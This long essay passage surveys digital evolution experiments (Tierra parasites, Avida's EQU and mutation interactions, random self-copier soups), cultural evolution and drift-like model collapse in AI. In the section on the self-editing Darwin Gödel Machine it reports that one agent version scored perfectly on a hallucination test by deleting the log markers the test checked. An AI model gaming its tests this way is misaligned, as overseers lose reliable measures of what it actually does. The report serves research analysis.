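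The programs compete because processor time and memory are limited. The system runs each program for a short time in turn, so one that needs fewer steps to copy itself can leave more copies. The soup fills up after about 400,000 steps, with some 375 programs. A routine that Ray called the reaper then starts removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, and those that make errors move forward, so old and faulty programs tend to be removed first. Tierra therefore meets all three of Lewontin's conditions without anyone scoring the programs.

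### Parasites, resistant hosts and cheats

Within the first few million steps of a run, Ray usually found programs that couldn't reproduce on their own. One kind arose when a single changed bit in the ancestor turned the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. But programs in Tierra can run one another's code, which they can't overwrite. The 45-instruction program reproduced by using the copying routine of a complete program nearby, and Ray called it a parasite.

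When Ray ran parasites and ancestors together without mutation, their numbers rose and fell in cycles, as in standard models of predators and prey. Parasites became common, ran short of nearby hosts and died off, and the hosts then recovered.

In other runs, hosts with 79 instructions took over, and some of them resisted the parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced for a while and then died out. Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally invaded such populations. One that he tested could coexist with a resistant host, but fourteen other programs of the same length could not.

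Ray also found "hyperparasites", which exploited the parasites. One was 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but 19 of its instructions were different. When a parasite ran the hyperparasite's copying routine, the hyperparasite kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the parasite's stored address and length with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyperparasite.

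Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, which left populations of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, because each relied on a neighbour to pass control back to it. Cheats of 27 instructions later settled between these cooperating neighbours and captured control as it passed. This sequence fits biologists' expectation that cooperation evolves more easily among relatives and attracts cheats.

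Some of the resemblance comes from Ray's choice of words. His parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for space and processor time, and *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) calls them "cheaters" instead. But their effect on diversity doesn't depend on the name. Ray started one community with 20 sizes of host, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million steps. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained after 35 million steps, including the parasite itself. Ecologists know of similar cases in which one predator or parasite keeps the strongest competitors from displacing the rest.

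### Mutations in Avida and in bacteria

Tierra showed that programs could evolve, but Christoph Adami, a physicist at Caltech, wanted a system for controlled experiments. He, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Its programs also copy themselves with errors, but they get extra processor time for performing calculations that the experimenter has chosen to reward.

Richard Lenski, who had started the long experiment with twelve populations of bacteria, first used Avida to repeat an earlier study of how harmful mutations combine. Suppose that one mutation cuts fitness to 90% and another cuts it to 80%. If they act independently, an organism with both should have a fitness of 72%. A lower figure means that the mutations make each other worse, and a higher one means that together they do less harm than expected. For larger numbers of mutations, biologists can describe the average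 pattern with

$$w(n) = e^{-\alpha n^{\beta}}$$

where $w(n)$ is fitness after $n$ mutations and $\alpha$ measures the harm done by the first. If $\beta$ is 1, the mutations are independent on average. Ten mutations with $\alpha = 0.1$ then leave 37% of the original fitness, but if $\beta$ is 0.8 they leave 53%.

One influential explanation of why sex evolved works only if harmful mutations tend to make each other worse. In 1997 Santiago Elena and Lenski tested this with 225 strains of *E. coli* that carried one, two or three mutations, and found no such tendency. They also examined 27 strains with pairs of mutations whose separate effects they knew. In some pairs the mutations interacted, but they reduced each other's harm about as often as they increased it.

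Lenski, Ofria, Adami and Travis Collier carried out the digital version in *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999). They evolved simple programs, which were selected only for fast copying, and complex programs, which were also rewarded for performing calculations. They then introduced millions of single and combined mutations and measured the mutants' fitness. The complex programs withstood single mutations better than the simple ones. Mutations commonly interacted in both groups, and combined mutations usually did less harm than they would have if their effects were independent.

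Caltech announced that digital organisms responded to mutations in ways "closely resembling" those of bacteria, fungi and fruit flies. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) reports that Lenski told the journalist Bill O'Neill his digital results matched his bacterial ones. They do match on the point Lenski set out to test, since neither system showed a general tendency for mutations to make each other more harmful. But interactions between mutations in the bacteria increased the harm about as often as they reduced it, while those in Avida mostly reduced it.

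How mutations interact in Avida depends on the conditions. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami let programs adapt to a high mutation rate and found that mutations became independent on average. So the finding that mutations often interact seems to carry over from bacteria to programs, but the direction of the interactions may differ even between Avida experiments.

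A different result, which researchers named "survival of the flattest", began in Avida and later extended to biology. At high mutation rates, programs that copied slowly but tolerated mutations outcompeted faster, more fragile ones. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, give a formula that helps explain this. If a fraction $p_d$ of mutations is harmful, the chance that a copy contains no harmful mutation is $(1-\mu p_d)^L$.

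When copying errors are frequent, a program can outcompete a faster one if fewer of its mutations are harmful. Suppose two programs each have 50 instructions and an error rate of 5% per instruction. If 80% of mutations harm the first program, 13% of its copies escape harm. If 50% of mutations harm the second, 28% escape. The second program wins even if the first program copies itself twice as fast. At an error rate of 0.1%, nearly all copies of both programs escape harm and the faster one wins. Biologists later tested the idea in viruses that infect bacteria. This is better evidence of a shared pattern than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because the digital result came first.

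### A complex function and its stepping stones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues asked whether random mutation and selection could produce a function that needs many instructions working together. They chose EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they match. The only logical operation in Avida's language is "nand", which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

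All 50 populations started from an ancestor that had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs could earn extra processor time for performing any of nine functions, including EQU. The two simplest functions each doubled a program's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32. These rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine would run about 34 million times faster than one that performed none.

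EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In one population that the researchers traced in full, EQU appeared after 111 steps in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half, because it destroyed a simpler function. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. The program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them also left it unable to perform EQU.

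The researchers then withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, testing 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU still evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% when every function earned a reward, a difference that could be due to chance. It evolved at least once under every combination, so no particular simpler function had to be rewarded. But when they rewarded only EQU, it didn't evolve in any of 50 populations.

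That control makes the result much more informative. The experiment supports, in computer programs, Darwin's claim that complex organs develop through simpler stages that are useful in themselves, sometimes for other purposes. It doesn't support the idea that complexity generally tends to increase. To apply the result elsewhere, a forecaster would need to know whether the intermediate stages were useful there too.

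The size of the rewards also matters. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Chase Nelson and John Sanford found that no new functions evolved in Avida when the fitness effects of mutations were about 7.5% or less. If the reward for keeping a function is too weak, copying errors can keep destroying it. Sanford rejects mainstream evolutionary theory, and the threshold applies to their Avida runs, not to living things. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the 2003 experiment, in which even the smallest reward doubled a program's speed.

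### Did the designers put biology in?

Almost any random change breaks an ordinary computer program, so Ray borrowed several features of living cells for Tierra. He gave its language few instructions because the genetic code has only 64 three-letter "words". Tierra's programs find pieces of code by matching patterns, as proteins find each other by shape, and each program's memory is protected, as a cell is by its membrane. *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (Ofria, Adami and Collier, 2002) tested how such choices, including the size of the language and the method of matching patterns, affect the speed of evolution.

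The biologist Francisco Ayala objected that "computers can give you only what you put in". Ray answered that he had designed no interactions between programs and that his ancestor program contained only instructions for copying itself. Canino-Koning and colleagues likewise argue that digital organisms really evolve, though on an artificial substrate, and that experimenters don't arrange the outcomes. Adami's early troubles with Avida support this argument. He told O'Neill that his team would leave it running overnight and find in the morning that evolution had taken a strange path because of a programming error.

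The reply rebuts the charge that Ray programmed his parasites, but it doesn't show that parasites would appear in every digital world. They could evolve because Ray let programs run one another's code. If he had forbidden it, the 45-instruction parasite would have died out. The evidence supports the claim that when programs can use one another's working parts, some may evolve to depend on them.

Program length also depended on Ray's settings. Fortuna and colleagues say that selection for fast copying made Tierra's programs shorter and shorter. This happens when every program gets the same amount of processor time, because a short program takes less time to copy. Ray could instead give longer programs more time. When he favoured length, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. Someone who saw only one setting might have mistaken its result for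 a general rule of digital evolution.

Tierra and Avida are also not independent cases. Adami acknowledged that Avida wouldn't have existed without Ray's Tierra, and it uses a similar pattern-matching method. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between systems with separate origins.

### Self-copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started their experiment without a hand-written ancestor. They filled a simulated soup with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a language with ten commands, so most byte values did nothing. In each round, the system picked pairs of programs, joined each pair end to end, ran it as one program and cut it apart again. The commands could change or copy bytes, so each program could alter itself and its partner.

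In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. Self-copiers took over only 3 of 1,000 random soups within the first 128 rounds, compared with 22% of soups when the researchers added one working self-copier at the beginning, so it is unlikely that many were present from the start. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

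Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, have since revised that explanation. Two of them had worked on the 2024 study, which detected self-copiers only once they had taken over. The new team built a detector that could find the first self-copier even if it soon disappeared. Interacting programs produced one after an average of 5 million programs tested, while completely random programs took 29 million. But when the researchers generated random programs in which half the bytes were commands, far more than chance would give, 450,000 programs were enough.

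That last figure depends partly on human knowledge, because someone had to know which bytes were commands. Knierim and colleagues also tried mutating 1% of the bytes at a time, a rate similar to that of the interacting programs. This took 440 million programs when all byte values were equally likely, but 4.1 million with the adjusted mixture. Random search therefore matched or beat interaction only when people had tuned it. Self-copiers still needed interaction to spread once they had appeared.

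According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in Lisp, a standard programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add a comparison of several languages. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. On a simulated Z80, a real processor from the 1970s, early self-copiers often gave way to better ones that used the chip's built-in commands for copying blocks of memory.

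In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, self-copiers never appeared, even after billions of program runs. Yet SUBLEQ can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can, and hand-written self-copiers spread readily in it. The shortest the researchers managed to write was 60 bytes, or 25 bytes in an easier variant of the language. The odds of producing a particular 25-byte sequence by chance are about 1 in $10^{60}$, though other sequences might work too. Self-copiers could therefore spread in all these languages, as substrate neutrality would lead us to expect, but whether they arose depended on the substrate.

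### Where the novelty stops

Ray counted a system as living only if it could copy itself and keep evolving structures that its designer hadn't planned. Tierra met this standard for a while. In his longest runs, which gave no advantage to short or long programs, program lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps. After that, Ray never saw communities dominated by substantially longer or shorter programs.

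Two communities died out soon after their programs grew past about 700 instructions. Ray suspected copying errors. He had left the error rate unchanged while the programs became about ten times longer. By the formula for perfect copies, a program of 1,000 instructions copies itself without error only 37% to 67% of the time, compared with at least 92% for the ancestor.

The list of rewards in Avida sets another limit. The population that Lenski and colleagues traced eventually performed all nine rewarded functions, after which no new calculation could earn a reward. Canino-Koning and colleagues note that, more generally, a population that reaches a peak in its fitness landscape tends to stay there and explore much less. They kept populations exploring by repeatedly changing the environment. Populations exposed to mild changes were better able to adapt to entirely new conditions than those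 exposed to harsh changes.

Life on Earth does not seem to have stopped in this way. In 1998 Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard compared the fossil record with Echo, another artificial world, and found adaptive activity that kept growing only in the fossils. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) describes ever-increasing complexity as still "difficult to capture in simulations". Fortuna and colleagues hoped to learn more from digital hosts and parasites that evolve in response to each other, but in 2013 they still listed it as an open question whether the richness of such communities has a limit.

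The 2026 experiments suggest that one missing ingredient is the combining of genes with separate histories, which organisms do through sex and through the exchange of DNA between lineages. In the random soups, pieces of code also joined together. To test whether self-copiers depended on building larger pieces from smaller ones, Knierim and colleagues blocked all but the simplest combinations. Self-copiers still appeared, though somewhat later. They concluded that these soups are not a good model of how living things combine genes, and that finding a good computational model remains an open problem.

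Artificial worlds might also be too small or run for too short a time. Researchers don't yet know which explanation is right, and they haven't reproduced the continuing novelty of life's history in self-copying programs. This doesn't mean that AI will stop improving, because people keep giving AI systems new tasks, data and designs.

### From short programs to trained models

Ray distinguished programs that copy themselves from data that other software copies. In Tierra the copying routine is part of the program, so a mutation can change how the program reproduces, which is how the first parasite arose. A trained AI model is mostly a file of weights, and people use separate software to copy it. Changing the weights doesn't change that software. The comparison with Tierra would be stronger for an AI agent that could copy its own weights to another machine.

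Survival of the flattest depends on frequent random copying errors, but computers very rarely make errors when they copy a model's weights. Models may differ in how well their abilities survive retraining, but a result about random errors would need new tests before anyone applied it to changes that developers choose.

The findings from the experiments on mutation interactions are just as hard to apply to AI. In a program of 60 instructions, removing one can destroy a function. The abilities of a large AI model are spread over billions of weights, and training adjusts vast numbers of them together. Researchers could damage a model's weights at random and measure how the effects combine, but they would still have to show that the results are relevant to the changes developers make.

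The 2003 result about stepping stones is harder to apply to AI than it may seem. AI developers also reward some abilities and not others, but the Avida researchers had a complete list of what earned a reward. Training a language model to predict text rewards anything that improves its predictions, including grammar, arithmetic and facts that nobody listed separately. An ability could therefore develop through rewarded stages even if the developers never meant to reward it.

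Some people cite Tierra's parasites as a warning about AI, but Ray didn't think digital evolution could predict what a particular lineage would become. He told O'Neill that it could not show what humans would evolve into or which disease would emerge next, because that would require modelling the whole planet.

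## Human culture as an earlier change of substrate

Inheritance has already moved to a new substrate once. For most of the history of life, organisms passed on nearly everything through genes. People also inherit languages, tools, recipes and rules by learning from one another. Nobody had to design this process, whereas Ray had to write the rules for Tierra.

A biologist who knew a lot about animals but had never met a human would probably have expected culture to branch like a family tree, pass from parents to children, gain new variants by accident, and change slowly. She would have been mostly right about the branching of languages, but the other three predictions would have been wrong to varying degrees.

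### Family trees of languages

Linguists build language trees from *cognates*, words in different languages that descend from the same ancestral word. English "tooth", German "Zahn" and Italian "dente" are cognates, though they don't look much alike. Linguists recognise cognates by regular correspondences between sounds, because unrelated words can resemble each other by chance. A computer program treats each set of cognates as an inherited trait that a language either has or lacks, and searches for the trees that best explain which languages have which traits. According to *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages*, the root of the Indo-European tree, which includes English, Hindi and Russian, is 6,000 to 7,500 years old.

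Independent checks support some of these trees. *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution* (Evans, Greenhill and colleagues, 2021) describes a tree of 400 Austronesian languages, a family spoken across island Southeast Asia and the Pacific. When researchers compared the tree with groupings that linguists had worked out by traditional methods, only 25 languages were possibly misplaced. The tree also implied that the family spread from Taiwan about 5,000 years ago, in bursts separated by pauses, and archaeology and genetics point to much the same history. Some of the people who wrote the review had helped to build the tree, but the archaeological and genetic evidence doesn't depend on them.

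Languages also borrow words, which a tree can't represent. Nelson-Sathi, List and colleagues (2010), in *Networks uncover hidden lexical borrowing in Indo-European language evolution*, estimated how much borrowing had gone unnoticed in 2,346 cognate sets, which covered 200 basic concepts in 84 languages. If languages had only inherited and lost words, the common ancestor would have needed a word for every set, about 11 times as many as a modern language uses for the same concepts. Allowing one borrowing per set brought ancestral vocabularies down to a modern size, and allowing three made them too small. By this estimate, borrowing had affected 61% of the sets. The figure depends on how linguists group words, since a second database gave 79%.

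Even so, grouping languages by how many cognates they shared reproduced the established branches with only two exceptions. A set counts as affected if it contains even one borrowed word, but only about 8% of the basic words in any one language were involved in recent borrowing.

Basic words are an unusually conservative part of culture, so other traits may have a different history. Evans and colleagues mention a tree of football codes that placed Canadian football close to American football, although Canadian football descends from rugby union. Anyone who draws family trees of AI models faces the same problem.

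Contact can also make languages less alike. Graff, Blasi and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of genetic admixture reveal similar rates of borrowing*, used genetic mixing as evidence that speakers of unrelated languages had met. Contact raised the chance that two languages shared a structural feature, such as a particular word order, by about 4 percentage points in one database and 7 in another. But 18% of the features in the first database and 8% in the second became less alike, perhaps because people wanted to sound different from their neighbours.

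*Networks of lexical borrowing and lateral gene transfer* (List, Nelson-Sathi and colleagues, 2013) compares the borrowing of words with gene swapping among bacteria. The imaginary biologist would have predicted culture better if she had studied bacteria instead of mammals, but she could not have known that beforehand.

### How fast culture changes

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. The artefact rates came from measurements such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses. He expressed both kinds of rate in *darwins*. If a measurement changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$ over $\Delta t$ million years, the rate is

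$$\frac{|\ln x_2 - \ln x_1|}{\Delta t}$$

Measured rates of change are lower over longer intervals, in culture as in biology. One reason is that changes in opposite directions cancel out. A finch's beak, for example, can get larger in a dry year and smaller in a wet one. It isn't fair, then, to compare a cultural change over ten years with a biological change over a million, so Perreault fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two at equal intervals.

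Over about a month, a typical artefact and a typical animal trait changed by the same amount. Over one year, the artefact changed by 2.2% and the trait by about 1.5%. Over 1,000 years, the artefact changed by 42% and the trait by only 6%. So culture changes faster, but by much less than people might guess from recent history, and how much faster depends on the interval. Comparing two years of AI progress with two million years of brain growth will therefore exaggerate the difference.

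Perreault measured only the dimensions of objects, and he doubted whether his results extended to institutions or social norms. Armand Leroi and colleagues later studied modern culture, using hit songs, 19th-century novels, articles in a medical journal and American cars, according to Inside Science. They found rates comparable to those of many animal populations. But Scientific American notes that biologists had studied several of these animals hoping to see evolution within decades, so the animals probably represent the upper limit of biological rates. The two studies may therefore be compatible.

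Perreault suggests two reasons why culture evolves so quickly. People can learn from anyone, so an idea can spread from person to person within a single generation. They can also improve what they have learned before they pass it on.

### Learning without variation

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson called this second process *guided variation*. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* that individuals change a trait in a consistent direction through trial and error or reasoning, and others then copy the result without being selective about whom they copy. Guided variation differs from cultural selection, in which people compare existing variants and adopt the one they prefer.

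Suppose that a crop grows best when farmers plant it 10 cm deep, but everyone plants it at 2 cm. Each generation learns the current depth, experiments a little and moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the best depth $H$. The average depth $x$ then changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \lambda(H - x_t)$$

If $\lambda$ is a quarter, the average goes from 2 cm to 4 cm, then to 5.5 cm, and so on. Selection can't raise the average from 2 cm unless someone already plants deeper, because farmers who only choose among their neighbours' methods could choose only 2 cm. The table below therefore assumes that 1% of the farmers plant at 10 cm at the start and that the ratio of deep to shallow planters doubles each generation.

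| Generation | Learning, nobody starts at 10 cm | Selection, 1% start at 10 cm | Selection, nobody starts at 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 cm | 2.2 cm | 2 cm |
| 5 | 8.1 cm | 4.0 cm | 2 cm |
| 10 | 9.5 cm | 9.3 cm | 2 cm |
| 15 | 9.89 cm | 9.98 cm | 2 cm |

Selection starts slowly but overtakes learning in the twelfth generation. In the long run, selection halves the remaining gap each generation, while learning removes only a quarter of it. Whether learning is faster therefore depends on how quickly people learn, how strong selection is and how rare the good variant was initially.

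In the Price equation, guided variation belongs in the parent-offspring term, so a prediction that included only selection would fail wherever people learn well.

### Are ideas copied at all?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that culture lacks the faithful copying that selection requires. People who retell *Cinderella* remember parts of it and rebuild the rest, so in his view each telling changes too much for selection to have stable variants to work on. The story survives because people tend to rebuild it in the same way. Sperber called the versions that retellings drift towards *cultural attractors*. The pumpkin coach may be one, since experiments have found that people remember slightly impossible things especially well.

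Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that copying and rebuilding are two ends of a range, and that only evidence can show where a given tradition lies. Parents naming a baby pick from existing names and usually leave the name unchanged, so selection describes baby names well. Folk tales lie nearer the rebuilding end. The answer can also depend on how closely one looks, because a story may change in every sentence and still keep its plot. According to *What are cultural attractors?*, most researchers in the field agreed by 2017 that both processes matter.

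This reply preserves a role for selection in some parts of culture, but Sperber's point also applies to the farming example. The same equation describes drift towards an attractor if $H$ stands for whatever depth learners find natural. If the soil gets hard at 6 cm, farmers may settle there even if their grandparents planted at 10. *Culture without copying or selection* stresses that this differs from guided variation, because the changes people make while rebuilding an idea may lean in one direction without making it any better.

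Both kinds of transmission occur in AI. Copying a file of weights reproduces it exactly, but a model that learns from another model's answers has to rebuild the abilities behind them, and what it rebuilds depends partly on its own design and training.

### Dennett on designed culture

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett argued that culture began as something close to natural selection and has become less Darwinian as people have come to understand what they are doing. He plotted this change on a version of Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian space. One end has traditions that improve without anyone knowing why, such as the Breton fishing boats that the French philosopher Alain described in 1908. The fishermen copied older boats, and the bad ones sank, leaving the better ones to be copied. The other end has an engineer who works out a hull on paper and rejects bad designs without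 building them.

Languages show both processes. Most words change without a plan, but in the 19th century speakers of Slovene deliberately replaced foreign words with Slavic ones, and speakers of Romanian replaced them with Romance ones. Nelson-Sathi and colleagues found traces of these campaigns in their network. Its two strongest links outside the tree connected Slovene to other Slavic languages and Romanian to other Romance languages.

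Dennett thought that design always involves some trial and error, since designers also try things and throw most of them out. He also thought that the trend could reverse, because engineers had begun to use evolutionary algorithms and deep learning to produce things that nobody fully understands. On his account, AI development is a mixture in which people carefully design the training procedure, and the training then finds weights that they can't explain.

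### Three kinds of evolution in one model

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) combines selection, learning and deliberate search in one mathematical model. Lo and Zhao call selection alone *Darwinian*. *Lamarckian* evolution adds guided variation and is named after the naturalist who believed that organisms inherit what their parents acquire. In *agent-directed* evolution, individuals also decide how many variants of themselves to try, generate them and keep the best one. J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted in 1991 that artificial organisms would evolve in roughly this way, and much faster than living ones.

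In the model, each individual chooses one of two actions. Every generation the environment rewards one action, the same for everybody, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction $p$ of its members choose it. A lineage that always made the likelier choice would die out the first time it was wrong. When the fraction is $f$ instead, the lineage loses growth equal to

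$$R_p(f) = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Lo and Zhao call this loss *regret*. They then change the environment once, so that the best fraction moves from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$, and count the generations a population needs to recover. A small group already behaves in the new way, and everyone else in the old way.

Under Darwinian evolution neither group changes its behaviour, and the adapted group simply outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution the rest of the population also learns, by the same equation as the farmers. An agent-directed population first produces $n$ variants per generation, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum $\rho$. An outside evaluator picks the best, and learning follows:

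$$f_t - p_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)(1-\rho U^*)(f_{t-1} - p_{\text{new}})$$

Here $U^*$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. Regret eventually shrinks at the rates

$$\kappa_D = 2\Delta, \qquad \kappa_L = -2\ln(1-\lambda), \qquad \kappa_A = \kappa_L + 2G_n(\rho)$$

where $\Delta$ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment and $G_n(\rho)$ is the average of $-\ln(1-\rho U^*)$, the gain from search.

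In the main example, the best fraction moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 is already adapted. Learning closes 10% of the gap each generation, and one variant can close up to half of it.

| Mode | Long-run rate | Generations until 1% of regret remains | Further generations until 0.1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 | 15 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 | 11 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 0.82 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

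The difference between 145 and 22 generations arises mostly because the adapted group starts out rare. Once that group has grown, selection is only a little slower than learning, as the last column shows. Each tenfold reduction in the group's starting share adds about 28 generations, and if the group is absent at the start, selection alone never produces it. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, which would eventually introduce it.

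Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run only if $\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$. In this example, learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. If it closes only 1%, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reduce its regret to 1% of the initial level, so natural selection alone would be faster.

The advantage of agent-directed evolution over learning is less of a discovery, because the model more or less assumes it. Every variant moves in the right direction, so an extra round of search can only help. But the benefit of adding variants shrinks quickly. Five variants cut the 6.2 generations to 4.1, and twenty cut them only to about 3.7. If each variant takes 5% of the resources of a round of learning, using five minimizes the total resources needed in this example. When a variant can close at most 0.5% of the gap, plain learning with no variants is best by the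 same measure.

Real searches are also less smooth than Lo and Zhao's model, in which a search never has to pass through a worse variant to reach a better one. In Avida, a search that always kept the best-scoring variant would have discarded the harmful step that led to EQU. The model also holds fixed the speed of learning, the reach of a variant and the number of variants. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a model of human culture in which innovations alter the conditions of later cultural change, and abrupt shifts can follow. Modelling a system that improved its own ability to improve would require something more like that.

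### A program that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is an AI agent that edits its own code. A language model proposes a change, tests measure the new version's performance, and successful versions become starting points for further changes. The agent rewrote its tools and working methods, but the researchers left the language model's weights unchanged. Srikanth and colleagues built a similar self-editing research agent, AIDE², in 2026.

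This variation is directed, and hardly any of it is accidental. Selection is based on test scores, but people chose the tests. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent claims to have run a tool that it never ran. It got that score by removing the log markers that the test relied on.

Their model has a counterpart to this failure. If the evaluator rewards a fraction other than the best one, search and learning move the population to the wrong fraction, and more variants only get it there sooner. Progress looks as good as before by the evaluator's measure. Natural selection still favours the few individuals with the right behaviour, but it may take a very long time to make them common. Suppose the evaluator in the main example aimed at 0.55 instead of 0.60. The searching population would get close to 0.55 within about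 ten generations. By the model's formulas, the correctly adapted individuals would then need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

This slow rescue also works only if some group has the right behaviour at the start, because selection can't correct a mistake that everyone has made. If AI developers all relied on the same flawed test, there might be no such group among them. Diversity among developers could therefore matter, as it does in the farming example.

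### Human brains throughout

Culture is a weaker precedent for AI than the phrase "change of substrate" suggests. Inheritance moved from genes to learning, but the learning took place in human brains, which genes had built. Writing and printing put information on clay and paper, but it had no effect there until somebody read it.

Brains may explain much of what is regular about culture. Acerbi and Mesoudi mention a proposal that the wicked stepmother in *Cinderella* is memorable because people evolved to favour their own kin. If so, natural selection on genes helped determine which stories last. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* reports that cultural traits also change at similar relative rates in different parts of the world. But people everywhere have much the same kind of brain, so this regularity might not hold in a medium without one. Language models have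 learned from human writing and may have picked up some human attractors from it, while a system that learned only by playing games against itself would have had no such source.

Culture isn't a fully independent second case, because the species that produced it is itself a product of biological evolution. The shared mathematics is also weaker evidence than it looks. The founders of the field of cultural evolution deliberately adapted their models from population genetics, so the equations were similar from the start.

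But AI models are also products of human culture, like the cars and medical articles that Leroi and colleagues measured. As long as engineers decide what to change, borrow methods from rivals and drop what fails, the history of technology is a direct precedent for AI rather than an analogy. The precedent becomes less direct as AI systems take over those decisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine edited its own code without a person having to think of the edits first, and we can't learn from the record of pots, songs or languages how fast such changes accumulate.

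## Patterns measured in populations of AI models

Some researchers now look for evolutionary patterns in AI models themselves, rather than using bacteria, digital organisms and languages as stand-ins. The most developed attempt begins with chance instead of selection.

### Drift and model collapse

Genetic drift happens because every generation is a limited sample of the one before. A rare surname can disappear from a small village in the same way, just because the last family with that name happens to have no children who pass it on. Biologists usually describe drift with the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation has $n$ individuals and each individual copies a randomly chosen member of the previous generation.

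Let $H$ be the chance that two random draws from the population give different variants. Two draws from the new generation pick the same individual with probability $1/n$, and then they can't differ. Otherwise they lead back to two independent draws from the old generation, which differ with probability $H$. On average, therefore,

$$H_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)H_t$$

In a population of 200, diversity halves in about 138 generations.

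AI models that learn from other models' output also lose diversity. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a loop in which developers fit a model to real data, generate new data with it, fit the next model to the generated data, and so on. The output gets worse, and rare content tends to disappear first. Researchers call this decline *model collapse*.

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026), a biologist at Imperial College London, explains why the two processes match. Gilestro represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or abilities, each with a probability. A child model trains on $n$ samples of its parent's output and adopts the frequencies in them. This is the Wright-Fisher model with training examples in place of individuals, a connection several groups had already noticed. Anything that copies frequencies from a finite random sample of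 its predecessor must follow the same equation, so the connection doesn't depend on AI models resembling villagers.

### How much real data is enough?

Migrants can bring lost variants back to a small population, and real data can do the same for a line of models. Suppose each child learns from $n$ samples of its parent's output and $m$ fresh samples of real data, whose diversity is $H^*$. There are $(n+m)^2$ ways to draw two samples from this pool, one after the other. In $n(n-1)$ of them, both draws are different inherited samples. In $m(2n+m-1)$ of them, the draws are different samples and at least one is real. Over the long run the line's average frequencies match those of the real data, so draws of this kind differ with probability $H^*$. Diversity settles where

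$$(n+m)^2 H = n(n-1)H + m(2n+m-1)H^*$$

and solving for $H$ gives the share of the source's diversity that the line keeps:

$$\frac{H}{H^*} = \frac{m(2n+m-1)}{n+2nm+m^2}$$

With 200 inherited samples, one real sample per generation keeps about 67% of the diversity and ten keep about 95%. Gilestro's simulations matched the formula to within 0.5%. When real samples are a small minority, the share of diversity kept is close to $2m/(2m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of real samples per generation, and barely depends on the number of inherited samples. Ten real samples would therefore keep 95% of the diversity even among two million inherited ones. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb, one migrant per generation, which is also a fixed number rather than a percentage of the population.

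Keeping 95% of $H^*$ preserves less diversity than it seems to, because $H$ depends mostly on common items. If the real data contain 100 equally common items, $H^*$ is 0.99. Keeping 95% of that leaves 0.94, the diversity of only about 17 equally common items. Gilestro treats rare items separately. An item with frequency $p$ appears among $m$ real samples with probability $1-e^{-mp}$, so a developer needs ten thousand real samples per generation to have even a 63% chance of including a one-in-ten-thousand item. The item can still be lost in the next round of sampling. The way real data are spread across topics also matters. In one simulation with ten topics, real data about a single topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten preserved 7%.

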